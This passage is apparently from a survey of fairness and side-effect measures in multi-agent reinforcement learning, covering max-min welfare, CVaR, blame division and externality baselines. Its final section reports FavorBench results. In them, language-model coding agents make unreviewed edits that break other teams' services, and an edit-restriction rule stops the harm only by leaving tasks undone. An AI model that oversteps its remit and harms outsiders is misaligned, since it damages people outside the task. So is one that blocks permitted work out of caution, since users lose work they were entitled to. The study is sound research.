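Maximising the lowest expected return is called max-min welfare, the limiting case of alpha-fairness. CVaR is the average team return over the worst share α of episodes, such as the worst 5%. In its formula, θ(u) is a quantile, meaning that the team's return is at or below θ(u) in a share u of episodes. U is the set of partners that agent 1 might meet. U can also be a set of conditions, such as wind speeds, so Garrido-Merchán pairs this maximin value with robust control, which engineers use to prepare for the worst disturbance.

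The expected lowest return cannot exceed the lowest expected return. In every episode, the lowest return is at most what any given agent gets, so its average is at most that agent's average. CVaR of the team return doesn't detect the problem in the coin example, because the team gets 10 in every episode.

### When luck evens out

If the agents flip the coin again in each episode, the one that does worse gradually catches up:

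| Number of episodes | 1 | 10 | 32 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return per episode of whichever agent did worse | 0 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.6 |

The lowest expected return, 5, is therefore a good measure for repeated play, such as two firms sharing a loading bay every day. The expected lowest return is better when a loss is final. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, give the example of a patient who undergoes a treatment once and gains nothing from a good average over many patients. Repetition also doesn't help if one flip settles all later episodes or an agent that gets 0 goes bankrupt, because the losing agent can't make up its loss later.

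Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, use nearly the same coin example to argue for scoring each episode separately, so that a policy that is unfair in every episode isn't called fair. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, argue instead that guaranteeing fairness requires averaging the returns first.

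The expected lowest return and the lowest expected return are both useful, because each can miss a problem that the other detects. Suppose policy C always gives one agent a return of 4 and the other 10, while policy D gives one agent 3 and the other 11, assigned by a coin flip in each episode. The expected lowest return is higher under C (4 against 3), even though the same agent does worse every time. The lowest expected return is higher under D (7 against 4) because each agent is equally likely to get 11, but one of them still gets only 3 in every episode.

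Some problems need more than one measure. Mertens and colleagues describe three workers who share three tasks involving toxic substances. Harm rises steeply at a dose of around 25 in a day or 400 in a month. The most skilled worker absorbs about 17.5 a day on the most toxic task, which is below the daily level but adds up to about 525 over 30 days. Relieving that worker would expose one of the others to about 28 or 56 in a single day. A schedule based on only daily doses or only monthly totals would therefore miss some of the harm.

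The two ways of averaging also differ in how hard they are to optimise. Suppose a planner has to divide indivisible items between two people who agree on what each item is worth. She can maximise the lower expected return by flipping a coin and giving everything to the winner, so that each person expects half the total value. Maximising the lower return in every episode requires splitting the items as evenly as possible, which is NP-hard. Fan and colleagues prove a similar result for the product of the agents' returns.

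A single planner who knows the environment can maximise the lowest expected return with a linear programme, as Mandal and Gan (2023) note in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*. The programme maximises t subject to E[Xᵢ] ≥ t for every agent i. Agents that choose separately may do worse, as in Go or Wait. Two agents might compete for a loading bay that is worth 10 to an agent that claims it alone, with both getting nothing if both or neither claim it. If they use a shared coin toss to decide who claims it, each has an expected return of 5. If they randomise independently, the lowest expected return is at most 2.5.

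### A mediator that chooses the leader

An agent can also end up worst off because another agent moves first. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to an action and the followers respond. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025), in *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study games in which the leader can change at every step. Each agent optimizes only its own return, and followers choose their best immediate response.

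In their version of Chicken, a leader that drives straight gets 7 and its follower gets 2, but if the leader brakes, both get 6. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a leader that defects gets 3 and its follower gets −2, while a leader that cooperates gets 2 and its follower gets 1. In a third game, the agents collect resources on a grid. If the leader goes for its favourite kind, it gets 5 and its follower gets 1, but if it goes for another kind, both get 4.

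The researchers add a mediator, a separate learning agent that tries to maximise the lowest expected return. It influences the game in three ways:

1. At each step, it picks the leader whose likely choices are best for the worst-off agent.
2. It keeps a record of what everyone has earned, so an agent that takes too much can lose the lead.
3. After the last step, it can threaten to transfer reward from one agent to another.

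The transfer is necessary because the final leader has no later turn to lose. In a test of the game Chicken without the transfer, an agent learned to brake for three steps and drive straight on the fourth. This gives the leader 25 and the follower 20 over the episode, instead of 24 each. With the threat of a transfer, the agent learned to brake every time.

The table shows what the payoffs imply for two players, with each pair's total in brackets. Episodes last four steps in Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the agents collect two resources in the grid game.

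| Game | One selfish leader throughout | Selfish leaders taking turns | Fair choices, taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 28, 8 (36) | 18, 18 (36) | 24, 24 (48) |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 12, −8 (4) | 2, 2 (4) | 6, 6 (12) |
| Resource collection | 10, 2 (12) | 6, 6 (12) | 8, 8 (16) |

Taking turns makes the returns equal even if every leader is selfish, so a Gini coefficient can't distinguish the last two columns, but the lowest return can. The order of averaging also matters. If a coin flip picked one selfish leader for a whole episode of Chicken, the lowest expected return would be 18, but the expected lowest return would be 8.

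Over five runs, the mediator raised the least-paid agent's return to the maximum in two- and four-player Chicken, and close to it in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It did better than a fixed leader, alternating leaders, and leaders chosen by vote. In the easier of two resource games, a two-player team did equally well with a simpler mediator that had no record of earnings and no transfers. In the harder game, where both agents had a selfish option, only the full mediator consistently got them to choose fairly.

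Dodwadmath and Maghsudi report the lowest return but not the total. If the agents in Chicken brake at every step, the total is 48, a third more than under a selfish leader. In all three games, the outcome that is best for the worst-off agent also has the highest total, so the experiments can't show how much total return a mediator would give up to help that agent when helping lowers the total, as it does in Unfair Coins.

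The threat of losing the lead may also fail to deter an agent from driving straight. Suppose agent B always brakes when it leads. Agent A could drive straight on the first step, lose the lead, and still get 6 on each of the three remaining steps, for a total of 25 instead of 24. The mediator deters this only if B would use the lead selfishly or if the final transfer also compensates for earlier steps. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi prove that the agents converge to the fairest policy, but they assume that leading yields more reward than following. In Chicken, this assumption fails once everyone brakes.

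### Optimising the worst few per cent

CVaR differs between the two drone teams that had the same average cost. Team A, which had a single cost of 100 in 100 episodes, averages 20 over the worst 5% of episodes, while team B, which had a cost of 1 in every episode, averages 1. Over the worst 1%, team A averages 100. A paper that reports CVaR should therefore state the share of episodes used. It should also say whether α is the share of bad episodes or the share of the rest, because a level of 0.05 in a paper about rewards can mean the same as 0.95 in a paper about costs.

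*RiskQ* (Shen, Ma and colleagues, 2023) trains teams to maximise measures like this. It defines CVaR as the average of all returns at or below the quantile θ(α), which is correct when returns have a continuous distribution but can otherwise understate how bad the worst episodes are. If a team gets 0 in 1% of episodes and 30 in the rest, its 5% quantile is 30. Every episode is at or below 30, so this definition gives the mean of all episodes, 29.7. The worst 5% of episodes average 24, which is what the paper's more general formula gives.

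The main difficulty is getting separate agents to choose the joint action with the best lower tail of returns. Methods such as QMIX combine the agents' separate value estimates, but a risk measure of the team's total generally doesn't equal the sum of the agents' individual measures. Suppose two agents independently get 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. Each has a median of 10, and their total also has a median of 10, although the individual medians sum to 20. *RMIX* (2021), which claims to be the first risk-sensitive method for Dec-POMDPs, computes CVaR for each agent separately. Shen and colleagues point out that this guarantees agreement with the team's CVaR only at α = 1, where CVaR is the ordinary mean.

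RiskQ instead builds each quantile of the team's return as a weighted sum of the agents' quantiles. CVaR is an average of quantiles, so if the weights are positive and the same for every quantile, the team's CVaR is the same weighted sum of the agents' CVaRs. Each agent can then maximise its own part. However, these parts only divide up a shared reward. In the coin example, RiskQ could represent the team's constant 10 as 5 for each agent, although one of them gets nothing.

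Shen and colleagues report promising results in risk-sensitive games and StarCraft, and researchers still use CVaR to train teams. *Cooperative Energy Scheduling of Multi-Microgrids Based on Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR to losses from cutting off electricity, but it adds up the losses across all the local grids, so the result also doesn't show which grid lost power.

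Whether risk-averse agents make good teammates is less clear. *Risk Sensitivity in Markov Games and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a systematic review, describes StarCraft experiments in which agents did better when they were neutral about risks from the environment and optimistic about one another. Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Price of Paranoia* that risk aversion about returns makes cooperation harder to sustain.

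In the Stag Hunt, suppose two hunters get 10 each if both hunt stag, a lone stag hunter gets 0, and a hare hunter always gets 4. An agent that maximises its average return should hunt stag if its partner does so at least 40% of the time. An agent that maximises the average of its worst 20% of outcomes should hunt stag only if its partner does so at least 88% of the time. An agent preparing for the worst possible partner always hunts hare, and two such agents get 8 between them instead of the 20 they would get by hunting stag together.

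Ganguly and colleagues derive the same effect for a related risk measure. Their formula for the size of the effect divides by the spread of payoffs one time too many, but the direction is right. They recommend that agents learn more slowly when their partners are unpredictable, instead of being risk-averse about returns. In their experiments, this kept cooperation near 100% under severe noise but failed when partners changed too much.

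This is good evidence that caution doesn't always help a team, but it comes from a simple two-player game and doesn't show that methods like RiskQ fail in larger tasks. Hunting hare may also be the right choice for someone who would starve after one bad day.

The return with the worst partner also depends heavily on which partners are in the set U. If one of them can ruin every plan, all policies score equally badly. Ganguly and colleagues avoid this by considering only partners within a fixed distance of an expected policy.

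### Problems with maximising the lowest return

Max-min welfare depends only on the worst-off agent's return. It ranks returns of 10, 10 and 10 equal to 10, 40 and 40, and ranks 10.1 for everyone above both. Mandal and Gan show that the measure violates Pareto optimality, because it can fail to register a gain that makes nobody worse off. Comparing the next-lowest returns can break ties, but 10.1 for everyone would still rank first. Generalised Gini welfare with positive weights for every agent avoids the ties and can rank 10, 40 and 40 above 10.1 for everyone.

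Another alternative is proportional fairness, which maximises the product of the agents' expected returns. Mandal and Gan prove that in a team of n agents, this gives each agent at least 1/n of what it would get under max-min. This guarantee is weak, since an agent in a team of three could get only a third of its max-min return.

Max-min has a more serious problem when no policy can help the worst-off agent. If one parcel robot has a broken wheel and earns 0 under every policy, all policies tie, including one that keeps the other two robots in the depot. If those two could raise its return to 0.1 by delivering 20 fewer parcels, they would have to do so under max-min.

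*Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits with Minimum Reward Guarantee Fairness* (2025) suggests a way around this for a simpler problem, in which the state doesn't change. It guarantees each agent a fraction of the maximum reward that agent could expect, and counts each agent's shortfall without offsetting it with another's surplus. A robot that can't earn any reward is guaranteed nothing, so the others can go on delivering. The fractions can't be too high, because two agents that want the same item can't both expect to get more than half of it. The rule can also preserve an existing disadvantage. If a firm's robot can earn little because the firm got the worst district, its guarantee will also be small.

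The lowest expected return is also hard to estimate from few episodes. If a researcher tests the coin policy for 32 episodes and reports the lower of the two agents' average returns, she will get about 4.3 on average instead of the true value of 5, because she always picks the unluckier agent. The error grows with team size. If ten agents have the same expected return and their results vary independently with a standard deviation of 10, the lowest average over 32 episodes will be about 2.7 too low on average. Training on the lowest return has the same weakness, since chance can determine which agent the algorithm optimizes for.

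A partial remedy is to use half of the episodes to identify the worst-off agent and report that agent's average return in the other half. This estimate tends to be too high instead of too low, because the researcher may have picked the wrong agent, so reporting it alongside the original estimate gives a rough range. The expected lowest return doesn't have this bias, because the researcher takes the minimum within each episode before averaging. CVaR needs much more data, since the worst 5% of 32 episodes is fewer than two episodes.

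## Robots that do harm only together: side effects on outsiders

Inequality indices, welfare functions and the lowest return all measure how team members fare. The shopkeeper isn't on the team, so none of them include her loss of 8 when the parcel robots block her loading door. Tests of one robot at a time can also miss this loss, because a single robot waiting by her door may leave room for a van to unload, while two side by side don't.

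In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024) study this kind of harm, which they call a negative side effect. They assume that robots cause little or none of it when each works alone. In their main example, warehouse robots block people's way through a narrow corridor when several carry large shelves into it at once. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) had already listed side effects in multi-agent settings as an open question.

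### From a joint penalty to separate policies

In Rustagi and Saisubramanian's model, each robot's movements and task reward depend only on its own state and actions, so it can plan its task alone. What connects the robots is a joint penalty for side effects, R_N(s). It depends on things in the environment that the robots can change, such as where the large shelves are. Their method, RECON, works as follows:

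1. Each robot computes the best policy for its own task and ignores the others.
2. A central monitor computes the joint penalty that these policies incur together. It already has the penalty function, either from its designer or from human feedback.
3. If the penalty exceeds a tolerance, RECON divides it among the robots.
4. Some or all of the robots plan again, each on its own. Each puts its task first and its share of the penalty second.

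In the last step, a robot considers only actions whose expected task return is within η = (1 − γ)δ of the best, where γ is the discount factor and δ is the loss of return the designer accepts. It then chooses the one with the lowest penalty. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 20, η is 2, so the robot would take a detour that lowers its return by 1 to keep the corridor clear, but not one that lowers it by 3, however much harm the blockage does. A cost budget instead limits harm first. Rustagi and Saisubramanian restrict their method to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic, for which putting the task first is easier to defend.

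Dividing the penalty lets the robots plan separately, but it loses information. Each robot's share depends only on its own state, such as being in the corridor with a large shelf, whether or not another robot is there, so two robots may both take the detour when only one needs to. To reduce this waste, the researchers revise only some of the policies, starting with those of the robots that have the most blame.

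### Three ways to divide the blame

Suppose two robots block the corridor only when both are in it, causing 10 units of harm. Leave-one-out blame assigns each robot the harm that removing it would prevent. Removing either robot prevents all 10 units, so the blame adds up to 20. The Shapley value averages the harm each robot adds over every order in which the robots could join, and it assigns each robot 5.

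RECON first gives each robot a weight and then divides the penalty in proportion:

bᵢ = ½ (R* + ε + R_N(s) − min R_N(s′)) and Bᵢ = R_N(s) × bᵢ / Σⱼ bⱼ.

The minimum is over states s′ that differ from s only in penalty-related features that robot i controls, such as whether it is carrying a large shelf. The constant R* sets the scale, and ε is a very small number. Either robot could have reduced the penalty from 10 to 0, so their weights are equal and each gets 5 of the 10.

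The rules differ more once there is a third robot. The table takes R* to be 10, the largest possible penalty, and ignores ε.

| Situation | Leave-one-out | Shapley | RECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two robots in the corridor | 10, 10 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Two in the corridor, one elsewhere | 10, 10, 0 | 5, 5, 0 | 4, 4, 2 |
| Three in the corridor, still at a cost of 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 | 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 |

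When three robots block the corridor, leave-one-out assigns no blame to any of them, just as it would if both agents chose Go in Go or Wait. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating failures of AI agents, addresses this by comparing the harm prevented by removing all the agents with the harm prevented by removing each one alone.

RECON avoids the problem because R* gives every robot some weight, but this also means it penalises robots that were nowhere near the corridor. With two robots in the corridor and 23 elsewhere, the 23 would receive 85% of the penalty. RECON still ranks the robots correctly, because each of the 23 receives half the penalty of a robot in the corridor. The small penalties also matter less here than they would in a penalised reward, since a robot compares penalties only among actions that are good enough for its task.

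Rustagi and Saisubramanian reject the Shapley value as too slow to compute for a few hundred robots. In their own experiments, however, the penalty depends only on how many robots share a feature, such as carrying a large shelf in the same corridor:

R_N = Σₖ βₖ log(αNₖ + 1),

where Nₖ is the number of robots with feature k, and α and βₖ are constants. The Shapley value here simply splits each term equally among the robots that it counts, which takes almost no computation. The objection holds only for penalties that depend on which particular robots are together.

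The formula also fits the corridor example poorly. The researchers chose a logarithm so that an eleventh robot would add little to the harm done by ten. But with α and β both equal to 1, a lone robot incurs a penalty of 0.69, compared with 1.10 for two. Whatever the value of α, one robot incurs more than half the penalty of two. The experiments therefore test harm that robots also do alone, unless the simulator applies the formula only when several robots are present.

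*AUDITA* (2026) provides some evidence on how accurate these rules are. It examined groups of language-model agents with injected faults, and 138 of the 145 failures had joint causes. On a set of maths problems, the average error in assigning responsibility was 0.22 for the Shapley value, 0.41 for a method that looks for a single point of failure, and 0.59 for a language model acting as judge.

AUDITA counts an agent as responsible only if it breached a duty, a condition that none of the three rules in the table includes. If robot 1 had reserved the corridor and robot 2 entered anyway, most people would blame only robot 2. Equal shares of blame may still be useful in training, where the aim is to find a policy that avoids the blockage, but they would be a poor basis for deciding which robot's owner should pay.

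Blame can also depend on earlier events. Suppose a third robot delays robot 1, so that it reaches the corridor at the same time as robot 2. RECON wouldn't account for the delay, because it assigns blame one state at a time and assumes that robots don't affect one another's movements. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to trace how an agent's action affects the outcome through what other agents do later.

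### Fewer side effects, by the monitor's own count

Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON on three simulated tasks, with five layouts of each. Underwater robots carried chemical samples past coral, kitchen robots had to keep food away from rubbish bins, and warehouse robots moved shelves. The researchers used teams of 25 robots and varied the share that revised their policies from 10% to 100%. RECON reduced side effects without revising many policies, so half the team revised theirs in the later comparisons. Some side effects remained even when every robot revised its policy, because completing the task still took priority over avoiding them.

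RECON produced lower penalties than the other methods across different team sizes. The other methods included the original policies, a leave-one-out method called the difference reward, and a "considerate" reward that treats the other robots as part of the environment. RECON took somewhat longer than the difference reward, at about 12 minutes versus 10 for 100 warehouse robots and 205 minutes versus 174 for 100 kitchen robots.

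The researchers then ran the coral task on two real wheeled robots, in a layout where some side effects were unavoidable. They used a version of RECON that learns to predict the penalty in states it hasn't seen.

| Method | States with a side effect | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Original policies | 40.3% | 5.4 |
| Difference reward | 38.9% | 6.7 |
| Considerate reward | 46.8% | 4.8 |
| RECON | 10.3% | 5.3 |

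RECON's advantage here is far larger than the variation between runs, so it clearly reduced the states that the monitor penalises. The effect on outsiders is less clear, because the same penalty function guides training and scores the result, and nobody measured damage to coral or asked warehouse workers whether they could get through.

### Harm compared with what?

A penalty for blocking a corridor describes one kind of harm. A more general measure is the externality, the change in outsiders' welfare that the team causes relative to a baseline:

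E(π) = Σⱼ [Vⱼ(π) − Vⱼ(π₀)],

where j runs over the third parties, Vⱼ is person j's expected welfare and π₀ is the baseline policy. A negative value means harm.

Suppose the shopkeeper's welfare is 40 both when the robots stay in their depot and when they follow policy A, which keeps her door clear. It is 32 under policy B, which blocks her door. Before the company bought robots, its vans blocked the door for longer, and her welfare was 25. A third policy, which would deliver the same number of parcels and also carry her stock in from the kerb, would raise her welfare to 43.

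| Baseline | Her welfare under the baseline | Externality of A | Externality of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle team | 40 | 0 | −8 |
| Previous practice | 25 | +15 | +7 |
| Best considerate policy | 43 | −3 | −11 |

Depending on the baseline, policy B leaves her 7 better off or 11 worse off, so the company could truthfully report a benefit while she truthfully complains of harm. Yet A is better than B by 8 in every row, because the baseline cancels out when we subtract one externality from the other. A company that only wants to choose between the two policies can therefore use any fixed baseline. But whether it can claim that its robots do no harm, and how much compensation it owes, depend on which baseline it uses.

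The baseline can also change how policies rank if the measure counts losses but ignores gains. For example, suppose two outsiders have welfare of 36 and 40 under policy P, and 40 and 34 under policy Q. Compared with an idle team that leaves both at 40, P causes a loss of 4 and Q a loss of 6. Compared with a previous practice that gave them 38 and 30, P causes a loss of 2 and Q causes none.

An idle team is a natural baseline for measuring the total effect of the robots' presence. Previous practice is a useful baseline for deciding whether to replace the vans, but a company can use it to take credit for doing less harm than before. The considerate baseline measures avoidable harm. If every way of delivering 30 parcels blocked the door, policy B's externality would be zero by this measure, although the shopkeeper would still lose 8 compared with an empty street. This baseline also requires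 finding the best considerate policy, which can be as hard as training the team.

A side-effect penalty has to account for changes that would happen without the robot. Suppose a robot's penalty depends on how much worse off people are than at the start of the episode. If a customer buys the last loaf in a bakery, later customers are worse off, so the robot has a reason to stop the sale. *Avoiding Side Effects by Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) calls this an interference incentive and instead compares the outcome with a default course of action, such as doing nothing. The loaf would have been sold anyway, so the robot isn't penalised. The paper proves that this removes the incentive in deterministic environments.

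Some baselines can make even hostile behaviour look harmless. In *Playing the Wrong Game*, Meir and Parkes (2016) study drivers who choose routes through a network where traffic causes delays. They compare each type of driver's delay with what it would be if all drivers were of that type. They prove that in networks built only by joining roads end to end or side by side, other types can't make the delay worse than this baseline, even if they are malicious. But if robot vans make up half the traffic on a single road where delay is proportional to traffic, replacing them with commuters would leave the delay unchanged, while removing them would halve it.

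### Leaving the kitchen fit for the next person

The externality can also go into an agent's reward. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, train one agent to care about people who use the same place after it has finished. Its reward at the last step is

α₁r₁ + γα₂F(s′),

where r₁ is its own reward, s′ is the state it leaves behind, and α₁ and α₂ are caring coefficients. F can be the others' expected future return or the lowest return that any of them might get. A third version averages the lower of each person's returns from s′ and from the starting state, so the agent loses reward for harming people but gains nothing for helping them.

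In one experiment, an agent prepares food with peanuts in a shared kitchen. If it ignores others, it leaves the kitchen contaminated and the next cook can't work there. Under a comparison method based on Krakovna and colleagues' work, the agent plans as if it will do the next cook's task itself. It takes one extra step to clean up, which would be enough for the agent but not for the next cook, who has an allergy. Only the agent that considers the next cook's abilities takes two steps to disinfect the kitchen.

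The agent can also preserve what people are able to do without knowing how much they value it. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, similarly define side effects by how they change other agents' ability to act. In a test by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, five others may later need a key to collect a package. The agent loses 1 for every step it takes and gains α₂ times the share of people who can reach the key:

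| α₂ | People who can reach the key |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 25 | 100% |

At α₂ = 5, giving the last person access is worth only 0.2 × 5 = 1 step, so the agent leaves the key where that person can't get it. Optimizing an average over outsiders can therefore exclude a minority, just as team return can be high even when one agent does badly.

An agent that gives too much weight to others can make outcomes worse. In a game where agents make boxes from shared tools, a small α₂ (the weight on others) led the first agent to return a key that the second one needed, while losing little or nothing itself. With a much larger α₂, it carried extra materials for the second agent, and their average reward fell. In another test, the agent gave one neighbour so much weight that it built a fence around the neighbour's garden. A third agent then had to walk farther, even though the first agent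 gave weight to that agent too.

In all these experiments a single agent learns, and the others follow fixed policies after it has finished. The method isn't designed for two robots that have to change their plans together. The considerate reward in Rustagi and Saisubramanian's robot test adapts this idea, and it did slightly worse than no consideration. They suggest that with so few robots the joint penalty was small and each robot became less cautious. But the gap of 6.5 percentage points is only a little more than one standard deviation, so it may be due to chance.

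### Charging each robot for the loss it imposes

Economists have long proposed making people pay for the harm they do to others. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to learning agents through a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. At each step, every agent i submits a value vᵢ(a) for each possible joint action a. The mechanism chooses the joint action a* with the highest total value and charges agent i

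pᵢ = maxₐ Σ_{j≠i} vⱼ(a) − Σ_{j≠i} vⱼ(a*).

This is the most that the others could have got if the mechanism had ignored agent i's wishes, minus what they actually get.

Suppose entering the corridor is worth 18 to robot 1 and 16 to robot 2, and a warehouse worker loses 10 if both enter. Both enter, because the total is then 34 − 10 = 24, compared with 18 if robot 1 enters alone. Without robot 1, robot 2 and the worker would get a total of 16. With robot 1, they get 16 − 10 = 6, so the mechanism charges robot 1 the difference of 10. Robot 2 also pays 10, by the same calculation.

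The charges therefore equal leave-one-out blame and total twice the harm. They give each robot the right incentive, because either one could prevent the whole loss by staying out, although the total would be wrong for splitting a bill. With three robots in the corridor, none would pay anything. The worker receives no compensation in either case, because the mechanism never pays anyone under this rule.

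The worker may even have to pay. Suppose entering is worth only 8 to robot 1 and 6 to robot 2. The best total is now 8, with robot 1 entering alone. Without the worker, both robots would have entered and gained a total of 14, so the mechanism charges her 6 for keeping the corridor passable. Ng and colleagues notice a similar problem in sales, where an owner would have to pay to keep her own goods. Their remedies include a rule that nobody pays when no sale takes place, but the mechanism then has to subsidise the sales that take place. If the worker were exempt from charges, she could exaggerate her loss without penalty.

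The mechanism also requires a lot of information, because an agent has to predict its future rewards and all its later charges to value a joint action correctly. Ng and colleagues show that reporting honestly is an agent's best choice if the others do too, but they assume that every agent fully knows the environment, and they call their assumptions extreme. They survey ways for agents to learn the values from experience, and note that honesty is harder to ensure while agents are still learning them.

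The penalty for a side effect also depends on how far ahead agents plan. In one of Ng and colleagues' examples, an agent that plans 50 steps ahead places no value on a treasure 100 steps away. By the same logic, if coral dies 100 steps after a robot passes and every agent plans only 50 steps ahead, the penalty for killing it is zero.

A simpler approach is to charge a fixed price for each unit of harm. Ng and colleagues simulate two oil refineries that would run at full capacity if pollution were free. A charge of $190 per ton of greenhouse gas cuts their combined emissions by about 90%. To set the right charge, an authority has to know how much damage a ton does. In a cap-and-trade system, the authority instead limits total emissions and lets the refineries trade permits. Choosing between a charge and a cap is much like choosing between a penalty and a budget when training a team.

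### People missing from the model

All these methods require someone to describe the outsiders. RECON needs a penalty function, the considerate agent needs to know what others might want, and the mechanism needs a value from everyone affected. The table shows the corridor outcomes when the worker's true loss is 10 but the model may be wrong. Entering is again worth 8 to robot 1 and 6 to robot 2, and the baseline is an idle team.

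| Worker's loss in the model | Who enters | Charges to the robots | Externality in the model | True externality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Robot 1 | 6, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Both | 2, 2 | −2 | −10 |
| Not listed | Both | 0, 0 | 0 | −10 |

If the model leaves out an outsider whom the team harms, the reported externality is zero, the same as for a team that does her no harm. A model that understated her loss would at least record some harm, which someone might investigate. Running more episodes of the same simulation wouldn't reveal the omission, because she would be missing from every one.

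Even when everyone is listed, their losses need to be in the same units. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note that agents' rewards may be on very different scales, and that choosing caring coefficients to correct for this can be hard. In the example above, a robot whose owner multiplied its reported value by ten would enter the corridor even if the worker listed her full loss. The VCG charge discourages such exaggeration only if the robot's owner minds paying. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanism requires agents to be on fairly equal terms, and can't restrain an agent whose welfare outweighs everyone else's.

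Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' method uses a probability distribution over what others might want, so a designer doesn't need to identify every person in advance. The distribution can include hypothetical people, such as a cook who has a 5% chance of being allergic to peanuts. If disinfecting the kitchen takes one more step than cleaning it, an agent that maximises the average will disinfect only if α₂ times the cook's loss is more than 20. An agent that considers the worst case will disinfect at any probability above zero, as long as the loss is large enough to justify the extra step.

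Other methods try to work without a list of people. Attainable utility preservation, which Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also discuss, penalises an agent for changing its own ability to pursue a set of goals, which can be chosen at random. It has avoided side effects in some simple problems, and it can protect people the designers didn't think of if they need the same things as the agent. But it may not penalise a robot for leaving peanuts on the worktop, because the robot can't have an allergy and the peanuts may not reduce its own abilities.

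## Tests of language-model agents: harm to outsiders and unequal allocation

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) presents FavorBench, a benchmark for language-model agents that write software. Two agents work in a code repository where three other teams also keep services. Those teams are outsiders who take no part in the work, but they have tests that show whether their services still run, so the benchmark can measure harm to them separately from the agents' own success.

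### Favours that break another team's software

Both agents run on the same model, but they have separate tasks and no shared reward. In each task, one agent (the requester) needs a change to a file that belongs to the other (the owner). A reviewer normally handles such changes and rejects harmful ones. The reviewer is available for two warm-up tasks but not for the ten scored tasks that follow. An unreviewed change that the owner makes for the requester counts as a favour, but offering or agreeing to help does not.

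In half of the scored tasks, the obvious change harms outsiders. In one, a service needs to fetch 1,000 items at a time, but a shared setting limits every service to 100. Raising the shared limit would solve the requester's problem but break another team's service, while adding a separate setting for the requester would harm nobody. Each of these tasks has a matching version in which the obvious change is harmless. The agents can run some tests themselves, but those tests still pass after a harmful change.

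A favour counts as harmful if an absent team's tests fail and undoing the favour makes them pass again. The main measure of harm is the share of trap-task favours that are harmful. The researchers checked that every trap has a safe solution, so all of this harm is avoidable.

They tested four models, with 50 runs each:

| Model | Tasks with a favour | Trap favours that did harm | Trap tasks with harm (estimate) | Trap favours that did harm, after trap warm-ups |
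|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 70% | 50% | 35% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60% | 70% | 42% | 52% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 43% | 75% | 32% | 43% |
| Claude-Sonnet-5.5 | 29% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The third column is the product of the first two and doesn't appear in the paper. It assumes that a model does favours equally often on traps and twins. Gemini has the highest harm rate per favour, but DeepSeek probably broke other teams' services more often because it did more favours. Harm per task is more useful to those teams, while harm per favour better shows how carefully a model helps.

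The last column comes from separate runs in which the warm-up tasks were also traps, so the agents could see the reviewer reject harmful changes. In these runs, the harm rate was lower by about half for GPT and a quarter for DeepSeek. This suggests that much of the harm came from not knowing about the other teams' needs. These percentages don't estimate how often agents do harm in ordinary work, because the researchers chose how many tasks would be traps.

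FavorBench also shows why a cooperation score can't replace a harm score, since its agents harm the absent teams by cooperating. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), by contrast, better cooperation would raise the score. It puts models in 1,535 high-stakes scenarios based on game theory and reports that frontier models reach the socially optimal outcome in only 61% of cases, often because they act selfishly or fail to coordinate.

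### Rules, message channels and penalties

Choudhury and colleagues tested several remedies, using only the GPT model. Telling the agents to send requests only to the reviewer reduced favours from 86% to 61% of tasks, but about 44% of the favours on traps were still harmful. Removing the channel where both agents could read all messages cut favours to 20% of tasks. A third of the remaining favours on traps were harmful, though that figure is based on only about 20 favours.

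Telling each agent to edit only what its own task required stopped all the favours and the harm they caused. But no requester could finish its task, so this rule, like keeping the parcel robots in the depot, prevents harm by leaving the work undone. In a smaller test of 100 tasks, where the reviewer stayed available throughout, favours again disappeared, and requesters completed 93% of their tasks instead of 54%. The agents apparently don't need a ban on helping when there is a safe way to get the change made.

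The researchers also tried to make favours safer without forbidding them. Each agent normally earns 10 points for every test its own work passes. Under the harm penalty, both agents also lost 10 points for every absent team's test that failed, and they received a record of these losses. In two other conditions there was no penalty, but the agents received reports of failures from earlier tasks. The basic report named the files responsible, and the causal report identified the exact change. All the tasks in this experiment were traps, so multiplying the favour rate by the harm rate gives the share of tasks with a harmful favour:

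| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Favours that did harm | Tasks with harm | Requester succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34% | 77.5% |
| Harm penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17% | 70.5% |
| Basic report | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21% | 83.0% |
| Causal report | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18% | 83.5% |

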